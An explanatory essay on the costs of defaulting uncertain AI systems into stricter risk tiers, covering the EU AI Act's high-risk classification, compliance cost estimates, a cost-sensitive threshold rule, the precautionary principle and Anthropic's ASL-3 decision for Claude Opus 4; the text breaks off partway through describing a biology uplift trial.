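# The hidden costs of putting uncertain AI systems in the stricter risk category

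## AI risk gates and what over-classification means

Governments and companies that try to control the risks of AI usually sort systems into a few risk categories, each with its own duties. The developer must decide which category a system belongs to before building, selling or using it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, works this way, as do the safety policies of the large AI laboratories and the approval procedures that some employers run for software their staff want to use.

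When it is unclear which risk category an AI system belongs in, a common answer is to choose the stricter one, on the reasoning that a needless precaution does less harm than a missed danger. The AI company Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This reasoning assumes that developers will go through the classification procedure whatever the result. A developer who expects the stricter category may avoid the procedure altogether, in which case the precaution protects nobody. The usual defence of caution leaves out how often this happens and whether the resulting loss can exceed the protection gained.

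A *risk gate* is a checkpoint where someone assesses an AI system and assigns it a category before anyone may build, release or use it. Each category is a *tier* with its own duties. For example, if a staffing agency writes a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, the assessor might place it in a light tier with almost no duties, or in a strict tier that requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and more.

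If the tool flagged applications that lack a certificate the job requires, instead of ranking applicants, its tier would be uncertain. The flagging could be clerical work, no different from sending back an incomplete form, or it could be the first round of rejections. A *stricter default* is the rule that such uncertain cases go into the more demanding tier.

*Over-classification* means placing a system in a stricter tier than its true risk warrants, and *under-classification* means placing it in a lighter one. A stricter default reduces under-classification but increases over-classification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tools are doubtful and 20 of them would harm applicants. Sending all 100 to the strict tier over-classifies 80 and under-classifies none, while sending them all to the light tier under-classifies 20. The stricter rule accepts the 80 over-classifications in advance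 in order to catch the 20 harmful tools, so they don't result from careless review.

Both definitions depend on a system's true risk, which is hard to measure. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that no official document, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidance, provides a method for calculating it, and that harms to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination have no obvious unit of measurement. It is therefore hard to prove that any particular system is in too strict a tier. It is easier to show that a rule captures systems for reasons only loosely connected to the harm they would do, and the AI Act has several such rules.

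### What over-classification is not

Complaints about AI rules tend to conflate two problems: overly burdensome duties and misclassification. Suppose the strict tier required a million-euro audit of every ranking tool, including those that clearly belong there. Developers would have good reason to object even if every system were classified correctly. The remedy would be to lighten the duties rather than move systems between tiers. The two problems are still connected, since every euro added to the cost of complying with the strict tier raises the cost of being placed there wrongly.

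Over-classification resembles a chatbot's refusal of a harmless request, such as when a recruiter asks for interview questions about a gap in a CV and gets a lecture on discrimination. But the chatbot misjudges one request while in use, whereas at a risk gate people judge a whole system, usually before anyone uses it. Strict-tier duties may lead to more refusals if they include filters on the model's answers. Still, a system can refuse too much even in the right tier, or may refuse nothing despite being in the wrong one.

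In American politics, "overclassification" usually means that officials keep documents secret that the public could safely read. Overclassifying documents and overclassifying AI systems both come from a wish to be safe when in doubt, and both cause harm that the person classifying does not feel. The AI case differs because a developer can take the system elsewhere, removing it from the process.

### How the EU AI Act sorts a system

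The AI Act is the most detailed risk gate in law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems are legal but must meet heavy requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and the rest have no requirements. Most classification problems arise at the border of the high-risk tier.

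An AI system can enter that tier by two routes. The first is for AI that is itself a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, where the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second is for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and it applies to the applicant-ranking tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, gives the fullest account of how the second route works.

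The provider, the Act's term for the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, begins with the list. Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

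Each area has an exhaustive list of use cases, and a system in that area counts as high-risk only if its intended purpose matches one of them. The employment entry includes systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission gives the example of a ranking tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, labels such as "high fit", or a list of the top five candidates. The tool is covered even if a human recruiter can overrule the list, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements falls outside the use case, as does one that answers new employees' questions about company policy.

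A system that matches the list is presumed to be high-risk unless the provider can demonstrate that one of four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. The first covers systems intended for a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed folders or detecting duplicates. The second covers systems that improve the result of work a human has already completed, such as by polishing a draft. The third covers systems that look for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's grading, or for departures from those patterns, as long as they do not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review. The fourth covers tasks that prepare an assessment, such as indexing and searching files.

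Because these are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, the European Commission wants them read narrowly. The recruitment examples show how small a difference can change a system's classification. Software that converts applications into one file format, or assigns degrees to standard categories without weighing them, may count as preparatory, but it is high-risk once it produces suitability scores. A program that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If it works out the necessary qualifications itself, it becomes high-risk. The flagging tool described earlier falls between two of the Commission's examples: detecting incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them, which may be exempt, and analysis that restricts an applicant's access to a job, which is not.

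The Commission reads the four conditions as the only ones, with no separate test of whether a system actually poses a significant risk. A ranking tool that fits none of the four therefore stays in the strict tier, even if its provider has excellent evidence that it does no harm. Gasiola and colleagues describe the same article as letting providers declassify systems that pose no significant risk in their concrete application, with the four conditions serving as indications of that. Under the Commission's narrower reading, more harmless systems stay in the strict tier. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

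An AI system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exceptions to high-risk classification. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or health. In an example from the European Commission, an employer uses software to check whether hiring decisions depart from the company's past pattern. This would normally qualify for an exception, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, which makes it high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that AI used in recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually profiles people in some way, so the exceptions may help few providers in those areas.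 The rule is easy to apply and hard to evade, but it applies however mild the profiling is, so it must over-classify some systems.

A provider that claims an exception must write an assessment and register the system in a public EU database before the system reaches the market. The assessment must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system matches an Annex III use case, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the assessment at any time. They can order a provider to make a wrongly exempted system comply, and can impose penalties if they find that the provider misclassified it to circumvent the rules.

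### Where doubt falls

The Act handles doubt differently depending on where it arises, and it has no general rule that doubt means high risk. If a provider cannot tell whether a system's purpose matches a use case on the list, there is no tie-breaker, and the European Commission suggests asking its AI Act service desk or the authorities. If the doubt concerns an exception, the provider has to show that the exception applies, under conditions that the Commission reads narrowly. A provider who cannot do so stays in the strict tier, so doubt about an exception in effect defaults to the stricter category.

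Software with many possible uses gets similar treatment. If a provider markets a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently rule out the high-risk ones, the European Commission holds that the system's intended purpose includes those uses, above all where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. The rule has wide reach now that AI agents, systems which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have become common office software. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents qualify as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They add that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk profile, which agents often lack. For example, an agent used to draft letters can later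 be used to sort applications.

Incentives reinforce the text, at least for a provider who stays within the process. Authorities can penalise a firm that wrongly claims an exemption, but the draft guidelines contain no penalty for excessive caution. Buyers may add to the pressure. Osborne Clarke advises providers to be thorough because customers will not buy a system if they disagree with its classification. But Gasiola and colleagues note that duties grow with the assessed risk, so providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) have a reason to seek a lower tier. They expect some to adjust a system's measurable features to get there, which they call "risk hacking", and they expect under-classification as a result. Their argument is legal and conceptual, and they do not count cases.

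The gate also relies largely on self-assessment. For Annex III systems, the provider decides which tier applies and whether an exception is available, and an authority may check afterwards. This makes the Act cheaper to run than a licensing scheme, but the party with the most to gain from a particular answer makes the first and most important judgement, and an authority has little to check if the provider keeps no written record.

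### The 2026 amendment and the draft guidelines

The high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing delays in technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the text.

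Because of the delay, the European high-risk tier is not yet in operation, so researchers cannot have observed how developers respond to it. For now, evidence about European developers is limited to what they expect or say they will do.

The change to registration is smaller. A provider who uses an Article 6(3) exception still has to register the system and document the assessment. In recital 22, which explains the change, the European Union's legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but ask for a more proportionate form of it. The operative text deletes two items from the information a provider must enter (points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, section B, in the 2024 version of the Act): a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the member states where it was available. The database will still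 show that the staffing agency claimed an exception and which one, but an authority that wants to know why will have to ask for the assessment.

In recital 7 of the same regulation, the European Union's legislators come close to admitting over-classification. They write that the old definition of "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a machine or a medical device counts as high-risk, was unclear and risked extending the high-risk tier "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The new text therefore excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar ends, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. While this change narrows the tier, other parts of the regulation lighten the duties that come with it, for instance by letting small firms submit simplified technical documentation.

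The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the delay played a key role in speeding the amendment through. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. The Commission then published the draft in three parts, covering general principles, Annex I and Annex III, with worked examples that it does not regard as complete. Comments closed on 23 July, after a one-month extension. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December, and the wording of the examples may still change.

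The draft also resolves some doubts against the provider. Osborne Clarke reads it as widening the high-risk category for AI inside regulated products. Many manufacturers had assumed that their AI was not high-risk if they may check the product themselves, without an outside certifier. The Commission's draft instead asks whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, which can be the case even when the manufacturer does the checking. Clearer guidance can therefore reduce the number of uncertain cases while increasing the number of systems classed as high-risk.

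### How many cases are uncertain

The best-known count comes from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit that helps companies adopt AI. In its 2023 study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the institute tried to classify 106 AI systems under the Act, all used in business functions such as human resources, finance and customer service. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The unclear cases were concentrated in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

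Those figures show how much the treatment of unclear systems can affect the high-risk share. If every unclear system turned out to belong in the light tier, 18% of the sample would be high-risk. Classifying unclear systems as high-risk by default would raise the share to 58%. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would face the high-risk requirements.

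The 40% figure is an uncertain guide to the present. The institute chose the systems rather than drawing them at random from the market, so the figure describes only its sample. The Act was also still a draft in early 2023, without the four exceptions now in Article 6(3). Legislators have since settled the wording and the Commission has published dozens of examples, which should have resolved some of the doubtful cases. But the exceptions also introduced new terms that are open to dispute, such as "preparatory" and "narrow". Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on the final text at a comparable scale.

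*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), a later study, looked at the people who do the classifying. The three researchers, all affiliated with Siemens, built a web tool that takes the user through a series of questions based on the Act: whether the system falls within the Act's scope, whether it is an AI system, whether it involves a prohibited practice, whether Annex I or Annex III covers it, and whether an exception applies. Two legal experts checked the tool's logic. The researchers then recruited 78 employees of one global company with more than 100,000 staff.

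In the first phase, eleven participants each classified a real project while at least two researchers watched. The projects ranged from controlling heating in buildings to detecting brawls in video from trains. Participants struggled with the definition of an AI system and with the term "safety component", which other EU laws define differently. Those whose systems had many functions or were still under development often could not classify them with confidence. Only half of those who answered a follow-up question said they had felt confident using the tool on their own.

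The other 67 worked alone while the software logged what they did. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine had trouble working out whether another EU product law covered their system and required a third-party assessment. That question belongs to the Annex I route, so it would matter little to the staffing agency but a great deal to an industrial company. Participants most often consulted definitions and worked examples. They rated access to an expert very highly, but fewer than one in ten clicked on the expert's contact details.

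The study by Schnitzer and colleagues is direct evidence that employees without legal training find the gate hard to use, even with a tool designed to help them. The researchers report misclassifications and say that uncertain users may carry on with a possibly incorrect answer, but they give no error rate and do not divide the errors into too strict and too lenient. One of the errors they describe probably made the classification too strict. When asked about prohibited practices, several participants thought of ways somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. All the participants came from one company and worked without its legal department, which the researchers regard as a fair approximation of a small firm. The researchers collected the data before the Commission issued its guidance on what counts as an AI system in February 2025.

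One study measures a share of systems and the other a share of people, and neither figure can be used as an error rate. Together, the studies make it reasonable to believe that uncertain cases are a substantial share of all cases. Neither study shows how many of those uncertain cases are truly low-risk and so would be over-classified under a stricter default.

### What the strict tier costs

The *burden* of a tier is the expense, delay and lost freedom to act that it imposes on the developer. Official figures exist only for the expense. In the explanatory memorandum to its April 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth around €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such a system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, where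 the use case called for it.

These numbers go back to a study that the Commission ordered from outside consultants, Andrea Renda and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021). The study also contains a higher estimate of €29,277 per system for meeting all the requirements, including human oversight, or about 17% of the €170,000. It estimated that a company without a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the Act requires of high-risk providers, would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

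The cost of a high-risk classification depends heavily on whether the firm already runs a quality management system. For a large firm that does, one more high-risk product costs perhaps €9,000 to €14,500 on the memorandum's figures, well under a tenth of the system's value. For the 42 or so unclear systems in the appliedAI sample, the total would be roughly €380,000 to €610,000, which is not ruinous when spread across many companies. A small firm's only doubtful product might be a tool that flags missing certificates. If that tool is classified as high-risk, the firm may also have to pay the fixed cost of a quality management system, which alone could exceed the tool's value. The 2026 amendment eases this burden by letting all small and medium-sized enterprises, no longer just the very smallest, meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way.

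All of these are forecasts from 2021, made before the final requirements existed, and nobody can check them against experience until the duties apply. They may have been too low. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union's legislators state that late standards and late national preparations made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they give no figure. The forecasts also leave out delay, and a few months without sales may hurt a start-up more than any of the sums above.

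### How developers might respond

A developer facing that burden can accept it or try to avoid it. *Avoidance* means any step, lawful or unlawful, that a developer takes to escape a tier or the gate itself. When avoidance succeeds, the strict tier's safeguards don't apply to the system, and the people they were meant to protect lose them. That loss is a *hidden cost* of the stricter default. It is hidden because a regulator who assumes that the same projects will come to the gate under any rule will not count it. Critics of strict gates suspect three responses in particular.

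One option is to avoid assessment. The staffing agency might drop the flagging feature, or never begin the project, so that no assessment is required. That is lawful, and applicants lose only any benefit the tool would have brought them. The agency might instead launch the tool without carrying out or recording an assessment, which is unlawful and exposes applicants to the tool without the safeguards.

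Another is to split the project. The agency could sell one program that extracts facts from CVs and a second that sorts them, each of which would look harmless on its own. The European Commission's draft treats components that together influence a decision as a single system, so in Europe splitting may fail if an authority notices it. There are other lawful ways to avoid the Act, and rules that depend on a numerical threshold are easier to avoid by splitting than rules that depend on purpose.

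The last is to use AI outside the process. A recruiter with 300 applications and no approved tool can paste them into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten. The Act still covers this, since an organisation that uses a system for a new, high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties, but the recruiter's employer may not know it has happened.

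## When unequal error costs favour the stricter category

If developers submitted the same systems whatever the rule, a stricter default would often be the right policy. The argument has four premises:

1. Assessors cannot tell, at a reasonable cost, which of the doubtful systems are dangerous.
2. A dangerous system in the light tier does far more damage than the strict tier does to a harmless one.
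3. The strict tier's safeguards prevent more harm than the light tier's.
4. Dangerous systems are common enough among the doubtful ones that the extra harm prevented outweighs the extra burden on all of them.

Anyone who accepts all four should send every doubtful system to the strict tier, even knowing that most of them do not belong there.

Experts on AI risk broadly accept that assessors will often be unable to tell which risk category a system belongs in. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) expect errors in measuring AI risk to persist. Their paper, *Risk Tiers*, draws on a meeting of people from government, industry, academia and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It recommends a safety buffer, a margin that keeps borderline systems from being placed in a lower tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poorer and where the possible harm is more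 severe.

Finance has a well-known case of costly under-classification. Michael Hsu, who ran the US regulator of national banks until February 2025, describes it in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). In the early 2000s, banks, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of repackaged mortgage securities. Hsu thinks this contributed significantly to the 2008 crisis, and adds that such errors tend to stay hidden until it is too late. Over-classification is easier to notice because firms with too many duties will complain.

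The staffing agency chose to build its tool and hopes to profit from it, while the applicants had no say. If fairness therefore entitles the applicants to more protection, the case for caution is stronger than comparing error costs alone would suggest.

### The threshold rule

Moving a doubtful project from the light tier to the strict one adds a certain cost, the difference between the two burdens. The benefit is uncertain, because the stricter safeguards prevent harm only if the project is dangerous. How much they prevent depends on each tier's *mitigation share*, the fraction of expected harm that its safeguards prevent among the projects that go through it. Multiply the harm a dangerous project would do by the difference between the two mitigation shares, and the result is the extra harm prevented. On average, the strict tier is the cheaper choice when

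probability of high risk × extra harm prevented > extra burden

which is the same as

probability of high risk > extra burden ÷ extra harm prevented.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects are doubtful and 10 of them are truly dangerous, but nobody knows which. Each dangerous project causes 100 units of harm if nothing checks it, and the others cause none. The light tier prevents 30% of the harm at a burden of 1 unit per project. The strict tier prevents 80% at a burden of 4. The extra burden is therefore 3 units and the extra harm prevented is 50, so the threshold is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. A doubtful project has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the strict tier is the better choice. The totals confirm it:

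| Treatment of the 100 projects | Remaining harm | Burden | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the light tier | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| All in the strict tier | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| A perfect test sorts them | 200 | 130 | 330 |

The same reasoning is standard in machine learning, where some of a program's classification errors may be much worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule that a program should choose the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

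Elkan's formula for two classes sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss, where each cost is the excess over that of the right decision. A harmless project costs 4 units in the strict tier and 1 in the light tier, so a false alarm costs 3. A dangerous project costs 71 units in the light tier (70 of harm and 1 of burden) and 24 in the strict tier, so a miss costs 47, nearly sixteen times as much. The threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 47), or 6% again.

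Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used set of German credit data came with a cost table in which refusing a bad borrower cost nothing and refusing a good one cost 1, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. A regulator could make a similar mistake by treating every correct classification as free, which would ignore the light tier's burden and the harm that gets past the strict tier's safeguards. With the numbers above, the regulator would get 4 ÷ (4 + 71), or 5.3%, which is close to the correct figure only because the two omissions partly cancel out.

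The result depends on all the inputs. If a dangerous project did 50 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 12% and the light tier would have the lower total, at 450 units against 500. If the strict tier prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would be 15%. Severe possible harm therefore isn't enough to justify the strict tier, because its duties can be expensive and protect few people.

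The threshold rule is also narrower than the usual slogan, "When in doubt, choose the stricter tier." The slogan puts a project with a 2% chance of being dangerous in the strict tier along with one that has a 30% chance, while the threshold rule puts only the riskier one there. A blanket default makes sense when assessors cannot tell which doubtful cases are riskier, but when they can, it ignores that information.

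Nobody has published the numbers that the rule requires for any real AI gate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the main frameworks in Europe, China and the United States and found none that sets a numerical level of acceptable risk or a way to check that a system meets it. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that an authority should set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system, and that statistical tests should then establish an upper bound on its actual rate. That would help estimate the probability of harm, but not how much of the harm a tier's safeguards prevent. For the AI Act, nobody can measure that until the high-risk duties apply.

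### What a better test is worth

A stricter default is one way to handle uncertainty about which projects are dangerous, and testing them is another. A perfect test would send the 10 dangerous projects to the strict tier and the other 90 to the light tier. This would cut the total cost from 600 to 330 units, not counting the test itself. The entire saving of 270 units comes from the harmless projects, which each avoid 3 units of unnecessary burden. Averaged over all 100 projects, the saving is 2.7 units each, so the test is worth at most 2.7 units per project.

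Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one catches 9 of the 10 dangerous projects but also flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Acting on its results brings the total to 431, so the test is worth up to 1.69 units per project.

Suppose the test catches only 5 of the 10 dangerous projects, with the same number of false alarms. It then clears 77 projects, of which 5, or 6.5%, are dangerous. That is still above the threshold, so even the cleared projects should go to the strict tier, and the test would not change any decision. Acting on its results would cost 619 units, more than using no test. A self-assessment questionnaire could easily be this weak. Schnitzer and colleagues saw employees misclassify their own projects while using one, but did not report how often.

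The 6% threshold already accounts for misses being worse than false alarms, so an assessor who adds a safety buffer for the same reason counts the severity of the harm twice. A buffer is easier to justify when the tiers have fixed cut-offs that weren't based on how harmful each kind of error is, or when there is reason to think the risk estimates are too low.

### When nobody knows the probability

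In practice, nobody knows that 10 of the 100 projects are dangerous. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) considers regulators who can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often at least give a range.

Assessors can sometimes choose a tier knowing only a range for the share of doubtful projects that are dangerous. If they agree that the share is between 8% and 30%, the comparison favours the strict tier throughout that range. If the range is 1% to 30%, the comparison does not settle the choice. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis wherever the limits of the range are known.

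When not even a range is available, some philosophers recommend *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome for any one project is a cost of 71 units in the light tier and 24 in the strict tier, so maximin selects the strict tier. It would do so even if only one project in a million were dangerous, which is why few people defend it as a general rule.

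The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin makes most sense when three conditions hold together: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what the cautious option gives up, and the alternatives could end in disaster. Stephen Gardiner later built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the disaster must be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree that a far-fetched threat is not enough.

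Sunstein doubts that regulators often meet the second condition. If they would give up almost nothing by avoiding a possible catastrophe, they should avoid it, and the advice is trivial. If they would give up a great deal, as they would by eliminating the worst cases from AI, then they do care about what they lose. But he defends maximin against economists' long-standing objection that it assumes unlimited aversion to risk, because the objection relies on the very probabilities that are missing. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what regulators would give up to guard against it.

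These questions show differences between AI gates that use the same wording. The worst case for a tool that flags missing certificates is that many people lose a fair chance at a job. That harm is serious but limited, and the burden of caution may be enough to end the product. For a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, the worst case is mass death, while caution may mean some blocked requests and extra computing, so the case for a stricter default is much stronger.

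Pessimism about unknown probabilities also differs from a dislike of bad outcomes, a distinction drawn in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. A pessimistic regulator would take the top of the probability range as the estimate. A regulator who gives more weight to worse scenarios could do so even if the probabilities were known exactly. For instance, counting each unit of harm twice would halve the threshold to 3%.

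### When a decision cannot be undone

Irreversible harm is usually worse than repairable harm, and counting it as a larger harm already lowers the threshold for choosing the stricter category. If better evidence is expected, the irreversibility of a decision is a separate reason for caution.

A project with a 4% chance of being dangerous falls below the 6% threshold, so it would go to the light tier. This example assumes that its burden and any harm are spread evenly over ten years, and that free evidence will show after one year whether it is dangerous. If the project can change tiers then, the light tier is still the slightly better place to start. Burden and harm together average about 2.1 units if the project starts in the light tier and about 2.2 if it starts in the strict tier.

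But suppose a light start can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download. The loss from a light start is now 3.8 units, because the evidence comes too late to use, while the loss from a strict start is still 2.2. Under these assumptions, the threshold falls from 6% to about 0.6%.

This reasoning supports the stricter tier while evidence is still coming in, but gives no reason to keep a system there afterwards. It can also favour the less strict tier, because moving a system down later will not revive a start-up that ran out of money while waiting for the decision.

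### Precaution has risks of its own

The stricter default is a form of the precautionary principle, whose versions Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sorts from weak to strong. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The European Commission's reading of the Article 6(3) exceptions is closer to Wingspread, since a provider whose system is on the list must show that the system qualifies for the lighter tier.

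Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but argues that strong ones give no guidance, because every option carries risks. Strict rules on genetically modified crops may protect people from unknown hazards, but may also deprive poor people of cheap food. A principle that forbids every action with a possible risk would forbid both the crops and the rules. He thinks people overlook this because they consider one danger at a time and neglect the wider effects of regulation.

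The objection also applies to AI. If a hospital waits a year for a diagnostic tool that works, some patients will go undiagnosed. Hsu argues similarly that banks, in hindsight, lost more by adopting digital technology too slowly than they would have risked by moving too fast, and that AI may now have reached the same point. This is his judgement from experience, and he gives no figures.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) gives the best-developed reply. Sachs, a legal scholar, argues that the burden of proof matters because it decides who has to do the research. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, the government had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, and basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in household goods. Makers of new medicines, by contrast, must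 justify them before sale, and this has not paralysed the drug industry. Sachs adds that a strong precautionary principle can include weighing costs and benefits, as long as the company has to do it. He accepts that the principle does not suit every risk.

Daniel Steel answers the charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent by proposing that a version of it is acceptable only if it never recommends against a precaution it also recommends, according to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A rule that required both banning and permitting a crop would fail this requirement, and its author would need a more careful one.

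Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis is also weaker against a stricter default than against a ban. He quotes the lawyer Richard Stewart's scale of versions of the precautionary principle. The strongest version prohibits an uncertain activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk, while a milder one allows the activity with the best available safeguards. The strict tier of an AI gate normally resembles the milder version. The staffing agency can still sell its tool if it has to keep logs and have a human check the output.

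The objection is right only that the comparison should count every loss. Suppose that delay in the strict tier deprived the public of 3 units of benefit per project, on top of the 3 units of extra burden on the developer. The threshold would double to 12%, and the light tier would be the better choice for the 100 projects. Caputo and colleagues agree in principle that lost benefits should count, but they report that nobody can yet measure them well and conclude that tiers should focus on harm for now. That is practical, but leaving out lost benefits treats them as zero, which lowers the threshold and makes the strict tier look better than it is.

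### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest example of a stricter default at a leading AI company. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy links sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic education in science or engineering to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy requires the higher level for models that reach a threshold and, according to Anthropic's announcement, for models the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

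*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic's previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold that the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, though it had not established that it did. It also wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to start improving them in use, a benefit that the threshold formula leaves out.

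The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase computing costs, and it offered exemptions to vetted users. It did not publish the total cost.

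Rawls's conditions fit this case fairly well. Nobody had a reliable probability estimate, the worst outcome was a catastrophe, and the downside of caution was modest by Anthropic's account. Even a small chance of an attack could justify the extra safeguards. To use invented numbers, if they cost $50 million a year and would prevent half of the damage from a $100 billion attack, they pay for themselves once the yearly chance of such an attack through the model exceeds 0.1%.

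"Could not rule out" is a weak standard on its own, because people can rule out very little. But Anthropic's own tests had also moved in a worrying direction. Those tests could distinguish between models, since Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic evaluated alongside Opus 4, did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic also kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that the stricter level was unnecessary.

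On the evidence available in May 2025, the decision looks sound. But we can learn little from it about how a stricter default works when a regulator imposes one, because Anthropic wrote the rule, assessed the model and bore the burden itself, and there was no reluctant developer who might have stayed away.

### Was Opus 4 over-classified?

A laboratory trial that began the following month bears on whether the safeguards were necessary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked unguided on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic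 sequence. Opus 4 was among the models, and the safety classifiers were off, so the trial tested roughly what novices could do without the most important ASL-3 protection against misuse.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were signs of a smaller effect. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also generally got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

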